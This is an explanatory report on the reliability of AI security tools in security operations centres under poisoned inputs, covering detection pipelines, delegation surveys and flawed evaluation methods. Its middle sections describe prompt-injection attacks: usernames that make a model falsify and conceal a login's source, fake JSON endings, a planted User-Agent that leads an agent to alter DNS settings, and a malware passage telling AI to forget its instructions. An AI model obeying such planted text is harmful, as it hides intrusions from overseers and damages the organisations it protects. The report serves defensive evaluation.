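# Whether AI security tools can be trusted when attackers can poison their inputs

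## What AI security tools read, decide and do

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. SOCs have used machine learning for more than a decade, mostly to filter spam and to flag unusual behaviour for a person to review. Some products now read an alert, decide whether an attack is under way, and disconnect a machine or disable an account before anyone in the SOC has seen the alert. Attackers supply some of the data behind these decisions, because their activity leaves log entries and they choose what goes into the emails, files and web requests they send. Before letting such a tool make decisions, a SOC needs to know how well it works both in normal use and when someone is trying to mislead it.

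### One alert, from sensor to containment

Hubbard writes for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that the core work of every SOC is to collect data, detect threats in it, triage the alerts, investigate the ones that matter and respond to real threats. An invented case shows how the stages connect. An employee in an accounts department opens an invoice attached to an email. The word processor starts a command-line program, which fetches a file from an address that nobody in the company has contacted before.

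The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which reports activity on the machine and can isolate the machine or quarantine its files. The EDR sensor records that one program started another, along with the user, the time, the command and a digital fingerprint of the downloaded file. Such records are a form of telemetry, which includes the logs, metrics, traces and alerts that monitored systems produce.

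The record then travels to the SIEM (security information and event management system), the central store in which a SOC collects and searches telemetry. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the SIEM has to parse logs in different formats, reconcile field names (one source writes "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress") and align clocks across time zones before it can apply rules and compare events with a baseline of normal activity. Missing data does as much harm as bad data. If only 10 of an organisation's 12 Active Directory servers, which manage Windows accounts and permissions, forward their logs, the SIEM misses events on the other two. CrowdStrike (2026), a large EDR vendor, says in a blog post that one dropped field can break a detection without anyone noticing. In the invented case nothing is missing, and the SIEM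 links the laptop's record to the email that brought the invoice.

The next component is the detection model, a trained classifier or anomaly detector that scores files, traffic or behaviour as malicious or benign. A classifier learns from labelled examples. It turns each file or event into a list of numbers, computes a score from them, and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. An anomaly detector doesn't need labels. It learns what is usual for a user or machine and scores how far new activity departs from that. A word processor that launches a command line would probably score high on both. Commercial products combine many such models. Microsoft says its automatic response feature uses graph models, boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models, which it trains and tunes on customers'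 telemetry, its own threat intelligence and lessons from past incidents.

The alert now reaches the newest component, the LLM analyst, a large language model that reads alerts and logs and classifies, summarises or recommends. An LLM analyst that can also use tools is an agent. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes one that runs and refines searches, collects evidence, then classifies the alert as a true or false positive and explains why. Unlike a detection model, which computes on numbers, an LLM analyst reads text. This matters a lot under attack because the SOC's instructions arrive in the same stream of text as the file name that the attacker picked.

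The last step is the containment action, which restricts something, for example by quarantining a file, isolating a machine, disabling an account, blocking an address or changing a firewall rule. Many SOCs automate these actions with a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which runs predefined sequences called playbooks. In this example, the agent returns "malicious" and a playbook isolates the laptop. This removes an intruder's foothold if the invoice was an attack, but causes a small outage in the accounts department if it was a real invoice with a badly written macro. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may treat regular behaviour as an incident, isolate it and disrupt services.

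### Three routes to a wrong decision, and two reasons to want one

Data poisoning means corrupting what a model learns from, whether training samples, labels, baselines or stored memory. The attacker does this while the model is learning, perhaps months before the decision they want to affect, and needs some way to write to the learning data. This may be easier than it sounds, because a vendor may train on samples that strangers submit, and a baseline of normal activity is built from whatever happens on the network while the model is learning, including an intruder's patient, repetitive behaviour.

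Agents with a memory give attackers another input to poison. CrowdStrike's agents learn from a "shared context layer" that collects every decision, correction and resolution in a customer's environment. The blog post describes this store as unique to each organisation, but a CrowdStrike press release from the same day (2026) describes a memory across "every agent, investigation, and tenant" (a tenant is one customer's share of the system). A buyer would want to know which description is right, because if customers share a memory, one customer's poisoned data could reach another.

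Telemetry manipulation feeds a security tool false or misleading records while it is running, without changing its model. An attacker might alter a malicious file until its measurable features resemble those of a harmless one, or delete log entries. The access required varies widely. Stopping a sensor from reporting usually requires control of the machine it runs on, whereas anyone on the internet can send traffic that a firewall will log.

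Prompt injection is text placed in data that a language model then treats as an instruction. It takes effect when the LLM analyst reads the text, and it often needs the least access of any poisoning attack. A string in an email subject or file name may be enough if it reaches the model. Customers partly control how much data the model reads. In Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Response (Preview)*, the agent receives an issue's ID, name, description, severity and category by default, and customers can link more fields to its prompt. Each extra field helps the agent investigate, but it also gives outsiders another possible way to get text into the prompt.

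Prompt injection can also become data poisoning if an agent reads an injected sentence and saves the resulting conclusion to its memory, where the next investigation will draw on it.

Whatever the route, the attacker wants one of two results. Suppression makes the tool miss or play down a real intrusion. Induced action makes the tool take a harmful containment action against its own organisation. In the accounts department the combinations might look like this:

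| Route | Suppression | Induced action |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Mislabelled samples teach the classifier that this kind of attachment is harmless | Mislabelled samples teach it that the company's invoicing program is malware |
| Telemetry manipulation | The record of the download never reaches the SIEM | Staged sign-ins make an administrator's account look stolen |
| Prompt injection | Text in the attachment leads the LLM analyst to close the alert as routine | Text in a log field leads an agent to block a supplier's address |

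Suppression is the older worry, but the risk of induced action grows as tools are given more authority to act. A tool that only recommends can waste an analyst's time but cannot lock anyone out. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a student paper at the SANS Institute, tested induced action on Microsoft's Defender. He built a test network with 18 users and imitated a hands-on intruder across several of their accounts until Defender's confidence passed its threshold for acting. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and left the domain inaccessible. The method did not depend on forged logs, because the suspicious behaviour really took place and only its purpose was misleading. The result shows that this outcome is possible,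 but not how often it would occur in real organisations, since the test used one small laboratory network and the simulated intruder could already act under several identities. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper.

### How much SOCs had delegated by 2026

Vendors' documentation is the best guide to what their products can do unattended, but it is poor evidence of how well they do it. Microsoft's documentation, the most specific, says that its automatic attack disruption can block all communication with a suspicious device, disable a user account, or leave the account active but limit what it can reach on protected machines. Two further actions, both in preview, block the IP addresses of devices that Defender does not manage and temporarily cut a compromised device off from most network traffic. The system takes all these actions without prior approval. The SOC can reverse them afterwards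 and can exempt particular users, devices and addresses, although Microsoft advises against exemptions.

A Microsoft spokesperson told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on, because even minutes of delay can be harmful. CrowdStrike also argues for speed, reporting that intruders take 29 minutes on average to move beyond their first foothold and that the fastest took 27 seconds. These are a vendor's figures, but they explain why vendors and customers want machines to act before people do.

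The other large vendors leave more of the choice to the customer:

- CrowdStrike lets customers set the autonomy of each workflow, from human approval to "fully autonomous execution".
- Google's *Triage and respond to cases* describes playbooks that isolate a machine when the agent's verdict is "Malicious" and only flag the case for review when it is "Suspicious". Customers have to opt in to the agents first, according to Google's *Agentic Automation*.
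- Palo Alto Networks keeps its agentic response feature off by default. Once on, an agent runs by itself but pauses before any action marked as sensitive until a user approves it. The safeguard is therefore only as good as the list of marked actions.

Google's marketing paper *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* promises to keep a human in the loop for final decisions, but the documented playbook above isolates a machine based on the agent's judgment alone. Both can be true of the same product because the customer writes the playbook, so a SOC has to read its own configuration to know how much it has delegated.

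Surveys suggest that most organisations let AI security tools do much less than the products allow. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product without customising it. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 39% of practitioners name automated incident response among their uses of AI, but only 7% of those using AI describe their deployment as fully autonomous. Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations* reports that 14% let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% require human approval and 13% accept only recommendations.

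The surveys suggest that between one in fourteen and one in seven respondents let AI tools act without a human in the loop, though the questions differed. Darktrace sells AI security tools, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which also sells them, so neither source is wholly disinterested. The figures may also be too low. Where a feature such as Microsoft's is on by default, a SOC manager may sincerely report a human in the loop while the software is already allowed to disable accounts. CSO Online recounts a 2025 incident, described by Enriquez, that makes this plausible. After an employee fell for a phishing message, Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that these measures were automated, so they took them for signs of a spreading intrusion and called in the security leadership.

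Security teams are probably giving AI tools more autonomy. *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a Help Net Security commentary from the vendor Exaforce, describes customers who begin with recommendations and gradually let the tool act within limits as its record improves. Exaforce has an interest in this trend, and the commentary gives no figures for the field. Bromiley reports that when practitioners were asked where they are confident in AI decisions without human involvement, 37% chose incident response and only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. This is odd and a little worrying, because a sensible response depends on confirming the threat.

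### The validation gap

Vendors have plenty of data on how their tools handle ordinary alerts, and it is some evidence that the tools can be trusted. Microsoft claims a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, measured on production data. By confidence it means precision, the share of a detector's hits that are real attacks. Even if the claim is accurate, up to about one hit in a hundred could be mistaken. The figure also leaves out attacks the detectors missed, and it doesn't measure how they perform when someone stages the evidence, as Enriquez did. A footnote to CrowdStrike's *Unleash mission-ready agents* defines the company's accuracy rating as the rate at which the AI's triage decisions match those of the company's own expert analysts. If a forged record fools both the AI and the analysts, the rating stays high even though both are wrong.

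Few customers measure the tools' accuracy themselves. Bromiley found that 45% of practitioners track the time and money AI saves, 25% track recall (the share of real threats that the tool catches) and 17% formally track its false-positive rate. Yet 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. Some SOCs use shadow mode, running the tool on live data and recording its decisions without carrying them out. Microsoft tests new detectors in a similar audit mode before release. Shadow mode is safe and takes few resources, but it tests the tool only against the attackers who happen to turn up, and perhaps none of them is trying to deceive it.

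The validation gap is the difference between what a tool's tests have shown and what people need to know before letting it act under attack. In Computer Weekly's *Confidence in AI-powered cyber must be earned, not assumed*, Haris Pylarinos argues that buyers should ask not only whether a tool works but also how it behaves when someone stresses or manipulates it. He runs Hack The Box, a security training company with a commercial interest in such testing, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

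Before a SOC lets such a tool act alone on the laptop in accounts, it would need to know where each input came from, who could have written it, and how often the tool is wrong when nobody is interfering. It would also need to know how much of the learning data an outsider must control to change the verdict, and whether one falsified record or one sentence in a file name can do the same. Finally, it would need to know how much damage the worst permitted action could do and how fast someone could undo it. Disabling the last working administrator account requires much stronger evidence than isolating a single laptop for an hour, so the SOC has to answer these questions separately for each action it wants to hand over.

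## Tracing who can write to each input

A SOC can start by listing everything the tool reads, including the logs and alerts that arrive automatically, the files and emails it opens, the feeds it subscribes to, anything it looks up during an investigation, and anything it has saved from earlier ones. For each input, the SOC asks who could have written it, what access that person would have needed, and which of the tool's decisions it can affect. The first two answers make up the data's provenance, the record of where it came from and who could have written it.

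A network diagram shows which device sent a record, but not who wrote its contents. A company's web server may be well protected and send its logs over an encrypted connection, but part of almost every line still comes from a visitor. The server fills in the time, the visitor's network address and whether the request succeeded. The visitor's software supplies the address of the requested page and the User-Agent, text that normally names the browser but can contain anything. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (2025) points out that the web's technical standard sets no maximum length for the User-Agent. The SOC therefore has to check who can write to each field, even when it trusts the source of the log.

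### The inputs and their writers

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists User-Agents, web addresses, DNS queries (requests to look up an internet name) and network traffic contents among the log fields that attackers control. The table adds the other inputs that a typical SOC tool reads.

| Input | Who can write to it | Access they need | Decisions it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
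| Web request fields | Anyone who can reach the website | None | Whether a visitor is attacking, and which addresses to block |
| DNS queries | Any program on the network, or an outsider who gets a machine to look up a name they chose | None, if a link or an image in an email is enough | Whether a machine is in contact with an intruder, and whether to isolate it |
| Attempted usernames | Anyone who can reach a login page or service | None if it faces the internet, otherwise a foothold on the network | Which accounts to disable and which addresses to block |
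| Email | Anyone who knows an employee's address | None | Whether to quarantine the message or open a case |
| File contents | Whoever made or altered the file | A way to deliver it, such as an attachment or a download | Whether to quarantine the file or isolate the machine |
| Threat-intelligence feeds | The publisher, and anyone whose reports it accepts | An account on a community feed, or a break-in at a closed one | Which files, domains and addresses the tool treats as malicious |
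| Analysts' verdicts | SOC staff, and indirectly anyone who deceives them | An analyst's account, or a convincing piece of staged activity | How the tool judges similar alerts later |
| Case notes | Analysts, other tools, and people whose messages an analyst pastes in | Sometimes only a support ticket | The verdict on that case and on cases the tool compares with it |
| The tool's memory | The tool itself, drawing on anything it has read | The same as for the least protected input that feeds it | Every later investigation that uses the memory |

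The entries will vary between organisations. For example, a login service that only office computers can reach is much less exposed than one on the internet. The list may also be longer. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), the security practitioner Jeff Brown adds firewall block logs, intrusion alerts, error trackers, mailboxes for reporting phishing, fraud alerts and vendor bulletins, several of which exist to collect text from strangers.

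File contents include text that the computer ignores, such as the comments programmers put in a script to explain it to other people. A log that records the whole script keeps the comments, and an LLM analyst reads them along with everything else. *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima's conference talk on forensic agents, cites a report by the security firm Sygnia in which comments of this kind manipulated the AI summaries shown to a SOC. Researchers at the AI Now Institute have also built an exploit against AI agents doing defensive analysis, the job a SOC would give them.

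Some inputs don't exist until the tool starts investigating. In one of Nakajima's demonstrations, a forensic agent gathers more information about a suspicious network connection, and a web server's reply carries planted text in its headers. The text leads the agent to omit the connection from its findings. A list of only the SIEM's data sources would miss this input, so the SOC also needs to list every lookup the agent can make.

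Memory is the hardest input to trace. Mitra, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgenticCyOps* that one corrupted entry can mislead other agents and later investigations. If the tool saves its conclusions without recording what it had read, nobody can later tell which ones relied on text from an outsider. Feeds and verdicts can also carry errors into later decisions, though they are usually harder for an attacker to reach.

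Once the table is complete, the SOC should look first at the rows where the attacker needs no access and the tool can take a containment action. Web requests and attempted usernames often meet both conditions.

### A stranger's failed login

Suppose a company has a remote login service on the internet and uses an LLM analyst that reviews failed logins and can change a firewall rule. A stranger tries to log in and fails, and the analyst reviews the attempt. Tom Neaves, a consultant at LevelBlue, tested parts of this path on Windows and on SSH, a common remote login service for servers.

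1. *The stranger types a username and a password.* They choose every character of both.
2. *The login service writes a record.* The password is dropped: neither of the failed-login records that Neaves shows contains one. The username survives. Neaves had read that Windows limits usernames to 20 characters, but when he put 120 characters in the username field and 120 in the domain field, the security log kept all 240. He told Microsoft, which decided that the issue did not need immediate servicing, according to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* (2026).
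3. *The SIEM parses and stores the record.* The username may survive, or the parser may alter it by cutting it short or changing its punctuation. The parser may also drop it if it doesn't recognise the field. Even then, the full text survives if the SIEM stores the original record beside the parsed one. Neaves's test doesn't settle what happens here, because his chatbots read log records from a database and he describes no commercial SIEM in between.
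4. *A rule raises an alert.* A rule that counts failed logins might put only the number of attempts and the source address in the alert, which drops the username. An agent that searches for the underlying records will bring it back.
5. *The LLM analyst reads the record.* In the Windows test, Neaves used the username and domain fields to ask for a different workstation name and source address in the summary, and to ask the model not to mention the change. The model complied. It attributed the failed login to a payroll computer and recommended investigating the false address. The planted text itself was dropped, since the summary gave the username as plain "Administrator" with no domain.
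6. *The agent changes a firewall rule.* If it blocks the address in its own summary, it may cut off the payroll computer and leave the attacker connected. If the firewall takes the address from the field that the login service filled in, the false address goes no further.

The fifth step is the most worrying for a SOC that relies on people to check the tool's work. A person reading the original record would notice that the username contains a sentence. The summary leaves out the attacker's text but is still affected by it, so someone who reads only the summary sees an ordinary failed login with a plausible source.

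Neaves's tests are a proof of concept. He shows one response per example and doesn't name the models. His short system prompt asks for a summary and doesn't warn about hostile text. His chatbots had no access to a firewall, so the sixth step is an inference from the others. A better-defended product might ignore the same text. The tests do establish that a failed login can deliver a usable amount of text to a model, and that the person typing it doesn't need a valid account.

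### Finding out what survives

In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026, John Seymour of Salesforce catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM. He then planted text in each field to test whether it reached the agents built on the SIEM and whether it steered them. The abstract lists four things an attacker might gain: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, an agent that can't reach any conclusion, and tool calls that the attacker directs. It doesn't report how many fields survived, which agents were steered or which defences worked, so the poster is useful here for its method.

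A SOC can copy the first half of that method without writing an injection. Someone enters a harmless, unique string as a username, then searches for it in the original log, the SIEM's parsed fields, the alert and the text that the LLM analyst received. A second attempt with a very long string shows where the system cuts text off, and a third with quotation marks and brackets shows where it changes them. The SOC can repeat the test with web requests, email subjects and file names. If the vendor won't show what its model receives, the SOC can't check the last stage, and it is safer to assume that the text reaches the model.

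Such a trace shows only that text reaches the model, not whether the model would obey it. Altering the text on the way may do little to stop the model from obeying, since models followed Neaves's instructions even though he had joined the words with underscores.

A strict data format does not necessarily keep data and instructions apart either. Nakajima's forensic agent received its evidence as JSON, which uses brackets and labels to show where each piece of data begins and ends. On a Windows machine he controlled, he created a scheduled task whose settings contained text imitating the end of a JSON record, followed by instructions. The agent misjudged where the data ended and reported no threat. With different text, it called a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task malicious and made up reasons. This attack requires much more access than a failed login does, but forensic agents are meant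 to examine machines that intruders already control.

### A blocked request that an agent reads

Neaves's chatbots could only write summaries. At the same conference, researchers from Tenet, an Israeli startup that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated an attack in which a stranger's text leads to a change in a company's infrastructure. Tenet calls the attack GhostJacking.

The best illustration involves Cloudflare, which routes and filters web traffic for its customers. The attacker sends a customer's site a request that Cloudflare's firewall is sure to block. The firewall then logs the request word for word, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the request's User-Agent field contains text imitating a security scanner's report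 of a problem with the site's DNS settings, which determine where the customer's web and email traffic goes. Later, an analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked events. The agent takes the text for a real finding, changes the DNS settings to "fix" it and reports the issue as resolved. The attacker can then redirect the customer's traffic to a domain of their own.

The firewall correctly kept the request from reaching the website, but it also created the log entry that carried the attacker's text to the agent. A SOC that treats blocked traffic as harmless would leave this input off its list.

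The attack depends on what the agent is allowed to do as well as what it reads. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent could read Cloudflare's data and change its settings through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to other software. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a similar and potentially vulnerable setup, six of them in the Fortune 500, but it doesn't claim that anyone attacked them.

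Tenet used the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code, and reports that Claude Code followed the planted text nine times out of ten. Neither is a SOC product, but the result matters to a SOC because reviewing blocked requests is ordinary security work that an analyst could easily hand to a general-purpose agent. The result is weaker evidence about a dedicated product that can't change DNS settings or has to wait for approval.

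Tenet's other two variants show how easy it is to fill in the access column wrongly. Datadog and Sentry collect logs and error reports from their customers' software, and both accept entries from anyone who holds the right key. Website code often contains these keys, because a visitor's browser needs one to report errors. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. Although both systems require a key, an attacker can copy one from a web page, and Brown advises treating both systems as open to anyone.

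The Sentry variant also involved two agents. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a false error report and repeated the attacker's proposed fix as its own finding. Cursor trusted Seer and ran the attacker's code. If a SOC's list gives "Seer" as the author of that finding, it omits the stranger who wrote the error report. An agent's output should therefore include a record of where everything the agent read came from. The same applies when one security product passes its verdict to another.

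Tenet reported its findings to all three companies and says they fixed what they could before the talk. It also says the companies acknowledge that they can't close the underlying gap themselves, which leaves customers to limit what their agents read and do.

### Attacks outside laboratories

Attackers have begun to write text for AI security tools to read, although the public examples are few and fairly crude. Nakajima quotes a passage from a malware sample, reported by the security company Check Point in 2025, that instructs an AI model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it has detected no malware. The writer evidently expected an AI tool to examine the file, but the passage alone doesn't show that any tool was fooled. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* mentions a phishing email with hidden text intended to confuse AI-based email triage, but adds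 that such techniques have not yet proved consistently effective at scale.

In April 2026, the technology site VentureBeat published a much bigger claim in an article by Columbus (2026), *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*. If that headline were right, attackers would already be taking over the kind of tool that SOCs buy on a large scale. However, OODA Loop's brief under the same headline opens by describing the targets only as "legitimate AI tools", and it says that nobody has yet exploited agents that can rewrite infrastructure in production at scale.

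The figure comes from CrowdStrike (2026), which wrote in a February summary of its report that attackers had exploited "legitimate GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations" by injecting malicious prompts. The summary didn't mention security tools. The full report describes what appears to be the original case. In August 2025, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to npm, a public library of code that developers download. The malicious code used AI command-line tools already on the victims' machines, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running that code.

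The tools were therefore general-purpose AI assistants of the kind developers use, and the "security" label seems to have come from the headline. The method also differed from GhostJacking. The attacker's code was already running on the machine and prompted the assistant directly, so the attacker didn't need to hide text in a log for an agent to read. The number also counts customers that ran the malicious code, and the report doesn't say on how many of their systems an assistant produced the commands. The case is good evidence that criminals will use whatever AI tools they find on a victim's machine, but it provides hardly any evidence about attacks on SOC tools.

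According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, coding agents also account for most of the new attack data in a 2026 report by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks. This may be because so many people use them, since 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks are coding agents. SOC agents are newer, and fewer of them can act alone.

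Some attacks on SOC tools are probably also missing from the public record. When an attacker tricks a tool into taking an action, someone tends to notice because a person loses access to a machine or an account. If the attacker instead gets the tool to close an alert, that alert looks like any other closed alert, and the SOC would have to reopen the original record to find the sentence in the username.

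## Measuring how well the tool works before anyone attacks it

Before a SOC attacks its own tool, it needs to know how well the tool works when nobody interferes. Suppose the tool misses 30 of 100 intrusions after a tester falsifies some logs. If it also missed 28 of them on untouched logs, the falsified records did little harm and the tool is weak. If it missed only two, the attack works very well. Results on untouched logs can also be reason enough to restrict the tool. If it often isolates healthy laptops when nobody is interfering, it shouldn't have permission to isolate laptops, whether or not anyone can poison its inputs.

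Vendors and researchers often publish clean scores, some as high as 99%. Many of these scores are correct for the test data but still mislead buyers, usually because that data contained far more attacks than a real network does or too closely resembled the tool's training data.

### When most alerts are false

A detector's true-positive rate (its recall) is the share of malicious events it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags. Precision, the share of flagged events that are real attacks, depends on both rates and on how common attacks are (the base rate).

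Suppose a company's systems produce 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- True alerts: 99% of 100 is 99.
- False alerts: 0.1% of 999,900 is about 1,000.
- Precision: 99 / (99 + 1,000) is about 9%.

About ten out of every eleven alerts are therefore false. If a playbook isolated a machine after each alert, about 1,000 of that day's isolations would be mistakes.

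Raising precision much further requires a lower false-positive rate, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of about 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate must drop to about 0.01%. To reach the 99% precision that Microsoft claims for its containment actions, this detector could wrongly flag only one harmless event in a million. A product can get closer to that by waiting until several signals indicate an attack, but waiting gives an intruder more time.

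Accuracy, the share of all events that the detector judges correctly, does not reveal this problem. This detector is 99.9% accurate, but one that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection more than two decades ago. Ignoring it is called the base-rate fallacy, and the mistake persists. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) surveyed researchers who had written security papers, and 77% of respondents agreed that the fallacy was frequent in their field.

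The same detector looks very different when attacks are more common:

| Malicious share of 1,000,000 events | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 900 | 99% |

A vendor could therefore measure 99% precision on a test set in which a tenth of the samples are malicious, while a customer gets 9% precision from the same product. Base rates vary this much between kinds of data. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that between 6% and 19% of Android apps are malware, whereas nearly all network traffic is harmless. A buyer should ask for the true-positive and false-positive rates and work out the precision for their own network. Even a rough estimate of their base rate will show whether to expect ten false alerts a day or a thousand.

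### How a test can flatter a detector

Once in service, a detection model has to classify files that didn't exist when it was trained. Many published tests don't reproduce this condition. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers shuffle their samples, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has been used as the test set. Because the samples are shuffled, a model can be trained on files from 2016 and then tested on files from 2014. Malware comes in families of close relatives, so the training data probably includes a relative of almost every test sample. In real use, the model would have no such examples when a new family first appeared.

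Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on two well-known Android malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They compared shuffled tests with a test in time order, in which the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. They also varied the share of malware. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1.

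| Test | Malware share in training and test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time order | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time order | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Putting the apps in time order cuts both scores sharply when the share of malware is realistic, but hardly changes them when 90% of the apps are malware. This is because a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on the 90% test, so even a bad classifier can score well.

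The corrections also changed which classifier looked best. Of the three the researchers compared, MaMaDroid had the highest published score but did worst over the two test years. A deep-learning classifier did best overall, although DREBIN beat it for the first few months.

A model can also pass a test by learning something irrelevant. Arp and colleagues trained a classifier that used DREBIN's features on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones. When the malicious apps came from Chinese app stores, the classifier caught 96% of them. When they also came from Google Play, it caught 85%. The address play.google.com was among the five features most strongly associated with harmless apps, so the classifier had partly learned to tell the app stores apart. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so the problem would have been easy to miss from that measure alone.

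Laboratory attacks may be too easy to detect to test a security tool properly. Kitsune, a network intrusion detector, computes 115 features for each packet of traffic and feeds them to a group of neural networks. One of its test datasets simulates an outbreak of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, on a network of three PCs and nine smaller devices. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a method that only counts packets in ten-second windows and flags unusual totals. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88% of the malicious packets and the counting method caught 99.6%. The researchers don't recommend packet counting as a defence, but its success shows that the simulated outbreak was too conspicuous to test whether the neural networks were worth using.

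All these scores depend on correct labels. Researchers often label a file by counting how many of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal, a scanning service, call it malicious. In TESSERACT, Pendlebury and colleagues treated a file as harmless if none did and as malicious if at least four did. They left out the files in between, about 13% of their source collection, to avoid penalising classifiers whose designers had drawn the line elsewhere. Arp and colleagues, three of whom also worked on TESSERACT, advise against removing uncertain samples from test data, because a tool will meet them in use. Even TESSERACT's corrected scores may therefore be slightly too high. A SOC makes the same mistake if it tests a tool only on cases its analysts were sure about, because it leaves out the cases where it most wants help.

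These problems were common in good research. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences over a decade and found at least three of ten pitfalls in every one. In 90% of the papers, the samples were at least partly unrepresentative. In 73%, the model was trained with information it wouldn't have in practice. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing their limits, and more than half didn't adequately examine attacks on the model itself.

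The apps are about ten years old, and neither study tested a product that a SOC could buy today. But the effect of time doesn't seem easy to fix. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even if their owners retrain them. Research on deepfakes provides more recent evidence that old test data makes detectors look better than they are. That research is probably also the source of a striking claim about security tools.

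### Where the 45–50% claim comes from

*How Do You Validate the Outputs of AI-Native Security Tools*, a blog post from the vendor Secure.com, claims that defensive AI detection tools are 45–50% less effective in real conditions than in laboratory tests. It gives no source, and its key takeaways restate the claim as one about accuracy, which is a different measure.

The numbers match those in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested software that detects faked video, audio and images. It reports that open-source detectors did 50% worse on video, 48% worse on audio and 45% worse on images than they had on older academic datasets. This study is the most likely source of the claim, though the match doesn't prove it. If so, someone turned a finding about deepfake detectors into a statement about security tools in general. The study didn't test malware classifiers,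 EDR products or LLM analysts.

The study measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. A detector whose AUC falls by 50% from a near-perfect value has therefore lost practically all of its effectiveness, although the blog post suggests it has lost half. The upper end of the range is also doubtful. The paper's main results for audio and images match its stated drops, but those for video work out to a drop of about 41%.

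Part of the drop occurred because the new material was hard to judge. It consisted of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, often because they couldn't tell whether it was real. The detectors had also been trained on older fakes made with older methods. When the researchers trained them further on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest, AUC rose by an average of 81% for audio and 58% for video, but only 4.5% for images. Outdated training data therefore caused much of the problem for audio and video.

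Commercial detectors also did much better than the open-source ones. The best had an AUC of 0.79 on video, 0.93 on audio and 0.90 on images, though the audio score may be too high. When the researchers couldn't establish from other sources whether a clip was fake, they labeled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors did, so the commercial detectors were scored partly against labels that depended on their own output.

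Newer detectors have roughly matched the best of those results. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.915 for its own detector on the same images, matching the best commercial detector within the margin of error. But the images are now two years old, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a detector can catch today's fakes.

Detectors often do worse outside the laboratory, as the blog post says, but the loss depends on the tool and the test, so a SOC can't estimate real-world performance by subtracting 45–50% from a vendor's score. When Pendlebury and colleagues put their realistic sample in time order, DREBIN's F1 fell by 36% and MaMaDroid's by 61%.

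### What public product tests measure

Independent testers avoid some of these problems because they don't sell the products. The best-known test is the ATT&CK Evaluations programme run by MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attackers' techniques. In the round that MITRE (2025) published in December 2025, testers imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees and abuses cloud accounts, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. The round included attacks on cloud systems for the first time and put more emphasis than before on whether products block an attack.

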